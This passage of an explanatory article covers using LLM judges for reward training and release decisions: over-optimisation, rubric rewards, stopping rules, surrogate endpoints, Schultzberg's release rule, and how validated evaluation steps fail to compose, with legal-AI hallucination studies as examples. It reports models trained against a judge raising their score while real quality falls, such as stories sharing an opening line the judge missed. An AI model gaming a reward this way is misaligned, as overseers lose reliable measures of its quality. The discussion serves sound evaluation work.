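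These results depend heavily on Gold, an Answer-Only judge from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues therefore had a different, larger judge compare the best stories from two of the settings. On the usual Elo scale, Gold's ratings imply that it would choose the Answer-Only story about 69% of the time in the first setting and 82% in the second. The larger judge chose it in 17 of 40 comparisons in the first and 25 of 40 in the second, or 52.5% overall. In the first setting, 94% of the Answer-Only stories began with the same line, which Gold evidently didn't penalize. The study shows convincingly that accuracy on old stories doesn't predict Gold's ratings of new ones, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the Answer-Only stories.

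Moving further from the starting model wasn't always harmful. When the researchers lowered the penalty for doing so from its strongest setting to its weakest, Gold's peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The distance at which moving further becomes harmful depends on the judge, the model and the length of training.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can make a reward easier to inspect, because the team can see which criteria a response met. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, calculated the reward as

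sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

If stating the refund deadline has weight 3, and asking for a photo and being polite each have weight 1, a reply that only states the deadline scores 3/5 = 0.6.

They used this reward to train two small models on medical and scientific questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results. In 10 of 16 comparisons, judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better models than judges that answered true or false. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than its true-or-false answers when checked against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Ratings produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all have the same score. These results fit the theory of reward variance,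 but many of the differences were small, and the judge that did best came from the same family as the grader.

It is also unclear how much the training helped. In a separate experiment, one of the two models scored 26.4% on the medical test and 36.5% on the science test without training. After training with the different judges and formats, it scored 25.5% to 28.5% on the medical test and 30.2% to 34.9% on the science test. The two experiments may have used different settings, but a comparison of rewards should always include the untrained model.

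Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, giving partial credit of half the reward for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could then work better, though in other cases it failed and partial credit succeeded. A shop whose bot is always polite but rarely gives the deadline should check that training makes the bot give the deadline more often, and doesn't just raise the total score.

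The choice of judge also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same kind of rubric reward from each of five judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. A combination that gave confident judges more weight and ignored responses on which the judges disagreed strongly beat each individual judge on two tests. One of them, GPQA Diamond, has multiple-choice science questions with known answers, so the advantage there doesn't depend on another judge's scores.

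Better rubrics may also help, but a rise in the training reward is poor evidence that they do. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that its refined rubrics raised one model's reward by up to 160%, compared with about 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. The gains also carried over to two benchmarks outside the training data, which is more useful evidence, although language models normally grade those benchmarks too.

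### Checks during training

Before the main run, the shop should have the judge score several of the bot's own replies to each of a few hundred messages. Many ties or a low within-prompt correlation would suggest that the bot will learn slowly or learn the wrong thing. If two judges both look acceptable, a short training run with each is a better way to choose between them than benchmark accuracy.

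Once training starts, staff should label fresh replies at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues avoided human labels because of the cost, and Razin, Shang, Raychev and their colleagues also used models to stand in for people, so little published guidance exists on how many labels to collect. In the earlier example, the share of sound replies fell by 5 percentage points between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, while the judge's average score rose. If those were two stages of a training run, labeling 200 random replies at each would measure the fall with a margin of error of about 5 points, and the shop would fail to detect the fall about half the time. With 500 at each, the margin would be about 3 points.

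Staff should label a random sample to estimate the failure rate, and separately read some of the replies whose scores have risen most, because overrated replies are concentrated there. They should do both without seeing the judge's scores. If they find a kind of fault that the judge overlooks, the shop can correct the judge and resume training from an earlier checkpoint. It then needs new labels to test the corrected judge on the bot's current replies.

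A held-out evaluator, which plays no part in the reward, can check replies much more often than staff can. Where possible, it should be a test with a definite answer, such as whether the stated deadline matches the policy. If it has to be another LLM judge, it should at least come from a different model family and use a differently written prompt. Staff should also check this evaluator on replies produced during training, because, like the judge that supplies the reward, it can agree with people on old replies but not on new ones.

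*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model with a rubric reward using 402 prompts, a fifth of them held out for validation. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass, then declined. In a small check, a different judge graded new responses from the starting model and a trained checkpoint. The result also favoured the checkpoint but was inconclusive. The later decline looks more like unstable training than over-optimisation, because over-optimisation would keep raising the training score.

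The shop should fix its stopping rule before training, when nobody has a favourite checkpoint. For example:

1. Every 50 steps, run the held-out evaluator on the same 500 messages, none of which the bot trains on.
2. Pause if the score hasn't improved for three checks in a row, or if staff labels show more faults than at the last check by more than the margin of error.
3. Go back to the checkpoint with the best held-out score.
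4. Have staff label a new sample of that checkpoint's replies, and use only those labels to report its quality.

The last step is necessary because the highest of many noisy scores is probably inflated by chance. A rising reward never justifies overriding the rule.

A step count copied from an earlier run is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter writer at about step 320. The two smallest writers were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. A KL limit taken from best-of-*n* selection would be no better, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning has to move much further from the starting model for the same gain.

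## Deciding whether to release a change without a live test

Suppose the shop has a new version of its bot, from either training or an edited prompt, and the judge scores it 3 points higher than the old one on stored conversations. The shop can release the new version, drop it, or run a live test (also called an A/B test). In a live test, the shop gives the new version to a random share of customers and compares their results with those of customers who keep the old one. This measures the effect on customers directly, but it takes time and may give some of them a worse bot. If the shop could rely on the 3-point gain in the judge's score, it could skip the test.

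An accurate judge isn't enough for this. The new replies may really follow the rubric better and still solve no more customers' problems.

### When a better marker meant more deaths

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement they use in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it is quicker to collect. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress those beats, so suppression looked like a good surrogate for survival.

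The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate despite improving the marker. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

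A marker can predict an outcome and still fail as a surrogate for it, either because the marker is a sign of the underlying damage and not its cause, or because the treatment also affects the outcome in another way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists failed surrogates, including bone density, which rose with a fluoride treatment that also increased fractures. A judge's score could fail similarly. If a prompt edit makes a support bot quote the refund policy in full, the bot's score may rise while customers give up on the longer replies.

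In the *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium*, Dr. Udelson suggests treating a change in a marker as a "probability signal" about the outcome. The shop would then ask how likely a 3-point gain is to accompany a real benefit.

### Four kinds of evidence

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, develops this idea into a release rule for AI products. The paper distinguishes four claims that people make about an offline score:

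| Claim | What it is about | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on outputs | Single replies | The judge's labels match people's |
| Agreement across models | Whole systems | The judge ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level surrogacy | Customers in one live test | Score and outcome for the same customers |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Changes to the product | Offline gain and live effect for many past changes |

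Only trial-level surrogacy directly supports a decision to release without a live test. The first two claims don't involve any live outcome. Unit-level surrogacy is easy to mistake for the evidence the shop needs because it does involve one.

Schultzberg defines unit-level surrogacy by a criterion the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. For the shop, it requires that once you know a reply's score, knowing which bot wrote the reply doesn't help you predict whether the customer's problem was solved. The score then accounts for all of the new bot's effect on customers.

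This can be true in every live test while the size of the gain says nothing about whether a change helps. Suppose the shop makes four changes:

| Change | Effect on score | Effect on problems solved, per point of score | Total effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

For example, higher-scoring replies might be more detailed, which helps customers with complicated refunds but annoys those who only want a tracking number. Each change meets Prentice's criterion, but a gain of either 1 or 2 points is as likely to come with harm as with benefit.

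A score can also fail Prentice's criterion and still predict the live effect. Suppose every new version is more accurate, which raises the score, and also faster, which is what customers respond to. If accuracy and speed always improve by matching amounts, the offline gain predicts the live effect perfectly. But among customers whose replies had the same score, those with the new bot still do better, so the criterion fails. The shop could safely use this score to decide on releases as long as accuracy and speed kept improving together.

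The shop usually can't check unit-level surrogacy for an offline score, because the judge scores replies to stored messages, and no customer will ever see those replies. To check trial-level surrogacy, the shop needs only the offline gain and the live effect of each past change.

### The release rule

Schultzberg's running example is also a support bot. The judge checks whether each sampled reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The live outcome is the share of tickets resolved with no handover to a person and no further contact within seven days.

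The figures are hypothetical. Across the company's changes, true offline gains average 0.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2, and true live effects average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared correlation between the two is 0.6, so true offline gains account for 60% of the variance in true live effects.

The company's records of 200 past changes would show a much weaker relationship because both measurements are noisy. The standard error is 1 point for each offline gain and 0.3 points for each live effect. The variance of the measured offline gains is therefore 4 + 1 = 5, of which 80% comes from true differences between changes. The variance of the measured live effects is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, of which half comes from true differences. The squared correlation in the records would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A team that mistook 0.24 for the true value might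 abandon a useful score.

The team corrects for measurement error by subtracting the average error variance from each measured variance and leaving the covariance unchanged. The squared covariance is 0.216, so the squared correlation rises from 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24 to 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

For a new change with a measured offline gain of *x*, the prediction is

predicted live effect = average live effect + (*c*/*A*) × (*x* − average offline gain)

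Here *c* is the covariance between true offline gains and true live effects, about 0.465. *A* is the variance of true offline gains plus the error variance of the new measurement, which is 5. The live effect varies around this prediction with variance

*v* = variance of true live effects − *c*²/*A* = 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.047

With a gain of 1 point, the predicted live effect is about 0.10 points, and the chance that the true effect is zero or negative is 33%. With a gain of 3 points, the prediction is 0.28 and the chance of no benefit is just under 10%. The gain at which this chance falls to the team's chosen limit is

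release threshold = average offline gain + (*z*√*v* − average live effect) × *A*/*c*

where *z* is 1.28 for a 10% limit. This gives +2.94 points. Replacing *z* with −*z* gives −3.02, below which the chance that the team is dropping a beneficial change is at most 10%. The team releases at or above +2.94, drops at or below −3.02, and runs a live test on everything in between.

The 10% risk of no benefit or harm applies to changes that score exactly at the threshold. Changes with larger gains are safer, so only about 5% of all released changes would have no benefit or do harm. But if developers keep editing each change until its score just clears the threshold, most releases will score near it, and that share will move towards 10%.

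A stronger relationship lets the team skip more live tests, though fewer than one might expect:

| Squared correlation of true effects | Release threshold | Released | Dropped | Tested live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even at 0.9, more than half of changes need a live test, because most effects are close to zero and a small prediction error can reverse their sign. Measuring the offline gain more precisely also helps. At a squared correlation of 0.6, halving the gain's standard error lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36.

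The rule limits how often the shop releases a change that doesn't help on average, but not how bad any single failure can be. A bot that solves slightly more problems but occasionally reveals another customer's address would still count as an improvement, so the shop needs a separate check for such failures.

### What the rule assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. The past changes and the new one come from the same class, with the same relationship between offline gains and live effects.
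2. The errors in the offline and live measurements average zero and are unrelated to each other.
3. The team knows how large those errors are.
4. True effects follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and the error in the new offline gain is also normal.

Schultzberg considers the first assumption the strongest. Suppose half of a company's past changes are prompt edits and half are model swaps. The prompt edits average −3 points both offline and live, and the model swaps average +3 on both. Within each group, the offline and live effects are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared correlation across all changes is 0.81, but the offline gain doesn't help the company decide whether to release the next prompt edit.

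People can also apply an unfavorable finding too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the heart trial's result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different conditions.

A team can define its classes more narrowly but may still miss differences that matter. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between offline and live effects. The estimated squared correlation was nearly right (0.34 against a true value of 0.33), yet 26% of released changes had no benefit or did harm, compared with the intended 10%.

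The second assumption is plausible if the offline score and the live result come from separate conversations, but much less so if the judge scores the same conversations that the live test measures. In simulation, when the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appeared to be 0.98, and the share of bad releases rose to 11.6%.

Many teams also run live tests only on changes that passed an earlier offline check. Their test records then cover a narrow range of gains, and subtracting the usual error variance can remove more variation than is left. In one worked example, this made a squared correlation of 0.6 look like 1. A team can correct for this if it knows what the earlier check was.

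Even when all four assumptions hold, the history of past changes may be too short. With 100 past changes and a 5% limit, 20% of the simulated histories produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, 6% did. Judge error that varies by system is a separate problem, because it biases the offline gain and a longer history doesn't remove that bias.

### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. Schultzberg excluded tests with faulty randomization or too few views and kept one headline change per test, which left 183 changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100.

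An estimated 93% of the variance in score differences and 74% of the variance in click differences was real rather than measurement noise, but the corrected squared correlation between the two was only 0.023. With a 10% limit, the release threshold was a gain of 134 points, which is more than the scale allows, so every change had to go to a live test.

The judge scored headlines for informativeness, but the live test measured clicks. Its instructions were to rate how clearly a headline conveyed what the reader would get, without holding back the point to force a click. A headline that gives away the point may well attract fewer clicks, so a weak relationship between scores and clicks is not surprising. A judge that tried to predict clicks might do better. The relationship might also be stronger for some kinds of headline change, but each of the ten kinds had only 9 to 27 changes, and Schultzberg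 could not distinguish the relationship from zero for any of them.

In the headlines example, the score is precise but nearly useless for release decisions. The rule released nothing, so the example doesn't test whether the rule keeps bad releases below 10%. The evidence that it does is a proof under the four assumptions, plus simulations.

### Releasing on the score hides its failures

Once the team follows the rule, it runs live tests only on changes with offline gains between −3.02 and +2.94. It releases changes with gains above that range untested, so it no longer learns how they affect customers. If large gains stop helping customers, perhaps because developers have learned to write prompts that score well with the judge, the remaining live tests can still give the same results as before. Schultzberg proves that without further data, no statistical test can rule this out.

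In one simulation, developers propose 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, pushing the true offline gain above 2 points makes the live effect worse. The team still releases about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now have no benefit or do harm. Monitoring the ordinary live tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to audit some releases. In each audited release, the team keeps a small share of customers on the old version so it can still measure the live effect. As with human labels, the audited releases have to be chosen at random to represent the rest. When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it began. The team then returned to live testing, which reduced the number of bad releases after the problem began from 59 to 23 per run.

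In the support bot example, released changes should improve the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. Eight audits, each as precise as an ordinary live test, would measure this average to within about 0.26 points, enough to notice if releases had stopped helping altogether. But if the team releases 14% of changes and audits 40% of those, it has to try nearly 150 changes to get eight audits. At one change a week, that would take almost three years.

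A small team should therefore audit every release, giving it eight audits in a little over a year. It would still run nearly as many live tests, but most customers would get the improvement without waiting for one. Auditing dropped changes can also be worthwhile, though this means giving some customers a version the team expects to be worse.

### Where offline scores matched live results

The best published evidence for releasing a change based on a judge's score comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares judge scores with live results for successive versions of a bot that answers questions about card deliveries. The live measure was a satisfaction score based on asking customers right after a support conversation whether they would recommend the service.

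Versions with fewer failures offline had more satisfied customers. Compared with the first version, V0, the later versions V8 and V10 had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower and satisfaction 37 points higher. V6 barely improved offline and barely changed satisfaction. On four criteria, the judges behind these scores matched the majority label of three analysts on only 73% to 89% of test items. The scores still tracked satisfaction, which fits the earlier finding that mistakes on single items can average out when the versions differ a lot.

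These versions differed a lot. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person, while later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards. Any reasonable judge should give higher scores for improvements that large, and customers should notice them too. Comparing every version with V0 also provides little evidence about smaller decisions, such as whether V9 should replace V8. Gupta and colleagues used judge scores to exclude unpromising versions before the live tests, so nobody knows how those versions would have done with customers.

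Results from two of the bank's other bots suggest that the relationship between judged failures and satisfaction may not carry over to a different product. For the debt management bot, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit limit bot, failures on two of the criteria fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The two bots were judged on different criteria, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a team that used one bot's results to predict the other's would have been badly wrong.

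In a second case, from Amazon, Divekar and Majumder (2026) evaluated two ways of rewriting search queries for a shopping service in India, where customers often mix Hindi and English. The first, T1, translated queries and corrected mistakes. The second, T2, also kept Indian terms such as "kurti" and corrected individual words by rule. People labelled the results of 100 queries in two hours, a judge labelled 8,400 more, and *PRECISE* combined the labels using prediction-powered inference. The offline measure was the share of the first four search results that were relevant.

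| | Old search | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge's yes-or-no labels alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Combined estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales in the live test | | +4.07% | +1.74% |

To protect company data, Divekar and Majumder shifted the percentages by a random amount, so only the differences between versions are meaningful. The judge alone put T2 slightly ahead, but the combined estimate put T1 first, as the live test did.

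The human labels alone also ranked T1 first, which makes the result less impressive. Divekar and Majumder report six such comparisons, which vary the number of search results and the strictness of the relevance definition. The combined estimate ranked T1 higher in three and T2 higher in three, while the human labels ranked T1 higher in all six. All the estimates correctly predicted that both versions would beat the old search. But the combined estimate gave little reason to choose T1 over T2, and Divekar and Majumder mention that T2 had at first looked better offline.

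The table suggests that the judge alone couldn't separate the versions because it shrank T1's lead over the old search from 5.0 points to 2.0. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a bias that inflated all the versions' scores similarly, but an equal bias would leave the differences between them intact.

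Successful comparisons of a single change can't establish trial-level surrogacy, however many there are. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) split the data from one advertising trial into 50 random parts and treated each as a separate live test. In all 50, the effect on visits had the same direction as the effect on purchases. But every part tested the same change, showing people an advertisement, so the result doesn't show that the effect on visits would predict the effect on purchases for a different change.

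Even ten different changes would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the shop has ten past changes from one class, with a correlation of 0.8 between their offline gains and live effects. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95, so the squared correlation could be from 0.12 to 0.90. With the support bot's figures, the team would release almost nothing at the low end and about a quarter of its changes at the high end.

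Until it has a longer history, the shop can use the judge as Nubank did, to decide which versions to test live. It may still reject a good version because of a bad score, but it won't release a bad version to every customer on the basis of a good score alone. The shop can also shorten its live tests. Amudala describes a study of 200 live tests at Netflix in which predictions from the first 14 days of user behaviour were consistent with the results after 63 days 95% of the time, although only 79% of the launches recommended on the basis of those predictions were right.

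## Joining separately validated steps into one argument

A shop that wants to skip the live test can usually point to several smaller studies instead. Staff may have checked the judge's labels, the judge may have compared two bots, and another study may have found that staff who review drafts before sending them catch 90% of the faults. The shop would like to combine these results and conclude that few faulty replies will reach customers.

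Composition means using the conclusion of one validated step as the premise of the next. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that sound studies of each step separately aren't enough to support the final conclusion, because the steps may not fit together. Reynolds mostly discusses benchmark scores, but the argument applies equally to a judge's scores.

### A record for each study

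Reynolds describes what each study observed, and what the next step needs, with the same five fields:

- Object: the thing tested, such as a model on its own, a bot with its prompt and search tool, or replies that staff have edited.
- Population: the rule for which cases count, such as all refund questions from last month.
- Conditions: the settings, tools and instructions in use, including the reviewers' instructions.
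- Outcome: what the study recorded for each case.
- Period: the dates and versions that the result covers.

Two steps can be joined directly if the end of the first matches the start of the second in all five fields. If a field differs, the team needs separate evidence, which Reynolds calls a bridge, to connect the two values.

Here is a record for a shop choosing between bots X and Y. An asterisk marks a value that doesn't match the one to its left.

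| | Check of the judge | Choice of bot | Human review | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Old bot's drafts | Drafts from X and Y* | Old bot's drafts after review* | X's drafts after review* |
| Population | Stored refund questions | Stored refund questions | Stored refund questions | All new questions* |
| Conditions | Policy supplied with the question | Policy supplied with the question | Bot searches for the policy; staff have five minutes per draft* | Bot searches for the policy; staff have one minute per draft* |
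| Outcome | Faulty or sound | Faulty or sound | Invented promises caught* | Faulty replies sent* |
| Period | January | March* | February* | July to December* |

The shop might describe all four columns as being about "faulty replies", which would hide most of these differences.

The important change between the first two columns is the object being judged. A judge that was accurate on the old bot may miss more of X's faults than Y's, so the shop needs human labels on drafts from both. The gap from January to March is probably harmless if the judge's model and prompt stayed the same.

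The next join is worse, because the review study counted only invented promises, such as a refund on an item the shop never refunds. Its catch rate therefore doesn't cover other faults, such as leaving out the refund deadline. The study also used drafts from the old bot, whose faults may be easier or harder to spot than X's. In the comparison, X and Y were given the policy with each question, so nobody knows how often either would fail to find it. The shop can close these gaps by running X and Y with their search tools, having staff review the drafts, and counting every kind of fault.

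The last join holds only if people with one minute per draft catch as many errors as people with five. Reynolds cites research finding that reviewers' ability to detect errors depends on their workload, their incentives and how common the errors are. The shop should therefore repeat the review study at one minute per draft, with every type of question. To keep the evidence current, it can test on the most recent messages and again whenever the bot changes. The shop still has to decide how many faulty replies it will tolerate, which no study can settle.

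### Steps that never meet

Reynolds calls the first kind of failure spurious adjacency. Two studies appear one after the other in an argument, but the second doesn't start from what the first established.

His example comes from legal research. A model answers 90% of test questions correctly when it is given the relevant legal texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the citations made up by a tool that searches for cases and drafts memos. A hurried reader might multiply the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of missed fabrications and expect one faulty memo in a thousand.

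Now suppose that in 20% of requests, the tool's search misses a precedent that the court must follow. The first study never tested search, and the second counted only made-up citations. If the lawyers aren't told to search again, one memo in five is still faulty after review, even though both original figures are correct.

#### Legal tools sold as hallucination-free

Something similar happened with real products. LexisNexis advertised that its research tool, Lexis+ AI, delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. The tools search a legal database and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that the companies had published no clear evidence for these claims, and ran their own tests of the tools.

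The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main test. The questions covered general research, differences between courts, mistaken assumptions and simple facts about cases. The researchers graded the answers by hand because they considered AI tools unsuitable for checking themselves. On a sample of 48 answers, a second grader chose the same category 85.4% of the time (kappa = 0.77).

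An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Thomson Reuters makes the last two tools. Searching a database did seem to help, since GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions without one, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

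The advertised claim fails at the outcome field, because a link to a real document doesn't show that the answer is correct or that the document supports it. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case with a real citation, but someone else wrote the opinion. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also have "hallucination-free" citations in this narrow sense.

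Reynolds uses the study as a real case of spurious adjacency, which seems right. He also treats the incomplete answers as examples of the missing-precedent problem, but they are weak examples because a lawyer can see that a tool has refused to answer or cited nothing. A better example is an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule about vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it, since a lawyer would have to read that case to notice the error.

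A law firm can't simply use these percentages as the first step of its own argument. Magesh and colleagues tested the tools between March and May 2024 and deliberately chose difficult questions, so they don't offer the figures as error rates for lawyers' everyday use. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that the companies have since released new products and that both disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. For a firm that uses a current tool, the object, population and period all differ from the study's.

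The study also didn't measure how many of these errors lawyers catch, and planning for a lawyer to check the drafts doesn't supply that figure. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who had filed a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters tool. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations, and the lawyer had left the checking to staff. The court held, in an opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that this fell short of his obligations. One case can't establish how often review fails, but it suggests that a firm should record who reviews the drafts and how.

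### Steps that meet but don't transmit support

Reynolds's second kind of failure can occur even when all five fields match. Suppose the shop has filled every gap in its record. It runs both bots on the same 1,000 requests under the same conditions, the judge labels every draft correctly, and the same staff then review all the drafts.

Some faulty drafts leave out something essential, such as the refund deadline, and others invent details, such as a free replacement. Staff catch half the omissions and all the invented details.

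| | Bot X | Bot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an omission | 80 | 20 |
| Drafts with an invention | 20 | 380 |
| All faulty drafts | 100 | 400 |
| Faults left, predicted from the overall catch rate | 10 | 40 |
| Faults actually left | 40 | 10 |

Staff catch 50 of the 100 omissions and all 400 inventions, which is 450 of the 500 faults, or 90%. The shop multiplies each bot's number of faulty drafts by the 10% that staff miss, and expects X to send 10 faulty replies and Y to send 40. X actually sends 40 and Y sends 10, so the shop has ranked the bots in the wrong order, even though the judge was right about every draft and the 90% is accurate.

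Omissions, such as a missing deadline, are plausibly harder to catch than invented promises, because they leave nothing on the page to check. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss LLM judges in settings such as hospitals. They report that the only way to check for omissions is still to compare the output with the source material by hand.

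#### The assumption behind the multiplication

If staff never spoil a sound draft, then for each bot

share of faulty replies sent = share of drafts that are faulty × share of faulty drafts that stay faulty after review

For X this is 10% × 40% = 4%, and for Y it is 40% × 2.5% = 1%. The shop mistakenly used the overall 10% as the second factor in both products, instead of 40% for X and 2.5% for Y.

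Reynolds gives the general formula. Let *B* be the system's score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final reply. Then

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*)

where the sum runs over the possible states *d* of the draft. The review study gives only P(*Z* | *D*), which ignores the score. Using it here is justified if *Z* is independent of *B* given *D*. For the shop, this means that once you know a draft is faulty, knowing which bot wrote it doesn't help you predict whether the fault will survive review. Prentice's criterion for surrogates has the same form. If the assumption is false, the multiplication can still give the right answer when the errors happen to cancel, but the shop has no reason to expect that.

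Without separate catch rates, the shop can learn very little about X from its totals. It knows that 50 faults got through review across the two bots. Anywhere from none to all 50 could be X's, so X's rate of faulty replies could be anything from 0% to 5%.

Choosing a bot also changes the catch rate. Once the shop picks X, staff see only X's drafts and catch 60% of the faults instead of 90%. They work as well as before, but the 90% depended on a mix of drafts that the shop no longer has.

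The same thing happens if the shop changes which drafts people see. Clegg and colleagues suggest sending an output to a person when several automatic evaluators disagree about it. That could save a lot of work, but a catch rate from a study in which staff reviewed every draft wouldn't apply, because the evaluators may all agree that a draft with a missing deadline is fine, and then nobody reviews it.

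Real systems differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. According to Magesh and colleagues, poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A lawyer who compares each claim with the cited passage would probably catch more of Westlaw's errors, and one who runs a new search would probably catch more of Lexis's. The study didn't measure this, so the effect on review is a guess.

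#### Repairing the join

The shop can fix its calculation if it recorded the type of each fault. Staff miss half the omissions and none of the inventions, whichever bot wrote them. So X leaves 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0 = 40 faults, and Y leaves 20 × 0.5 + 380 × 0 = 10. If the judge returned only "faulty" or "sound", someone has to relabel 500 drafts by fault type.

Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to keep results for individual items as well as averages. He cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and ran 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 percentage points on average, but the gains and losses largely offset each other, so the average score moved by less than 1 point.

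Even after the correct calculation, a shop with few staff could reasonably prefer X and add a step that checks every reply for the deadline. With Y, staff would have to correct 390 drafts per thousand, compared with 60 with X, and they might become less careful with that many to fix.

The final estimate also has to include the uncertainty from every step. Suppose a bot's draft fault rate is 10%, measured on 1,000 drafts, and staff caught 90 of 100 faults in the review study. If the independence assumption holds, about 1% of the replies sent will be faulty. Treating the 90% catch rate as exact gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but including the uncertainty in that rate raises it to about 0.6. The margin can be wider if the two studies share a source of error, such as the same judge.

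### Convergence and replacement

A team may list several studies as convergent evidence, where each separately supports the same claim, rather than as a chain, where one result is a premise for the next. For example, if the judge finds fewer faults in X's drafts and customers in a survey prefer X's replies, both results support the claim that X writes better replies.

Convergence can make a claim about the drafts more credible without supporting any later step. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological tests designed for people. The test scores correlated as theory predicts, for instance between sexism and racism. But the models' ranking by test score didn't match their ranking by behaviour on corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

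In replacement, the team tests the final outcome directly and no longer needs the chain. Reynolds works through an invented case of an Ontario law firm that wants to use a drafting tool for two kinds of employment question. The firm doesn't try to argue from the model's benchmark score. It does the following:

1. It takes 200 past requests of each kind, all later than the files it used to develop the tool.
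2. Two lawyers list the precedents that each memo must cite, before they see any output.
3. The tool drafts the memos, and other lawyers review them under the firm's normal procedure.
4. Scorers who work blind count the faulty memos before and after review. A memo is faulty if a citation leads nowhere or doesn't support its claim, or if a required precedent is missing.
5. The firm approves a use only if the 95% upper bound on the fault rate after review is below 3% and no citation that leads nowhere remains.

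The tool also drafts each memo a second time, with irrelevant but similar-looking cases added to its search results. Three of the four invented results are:

| | Faulty drafts | Faulty after review | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
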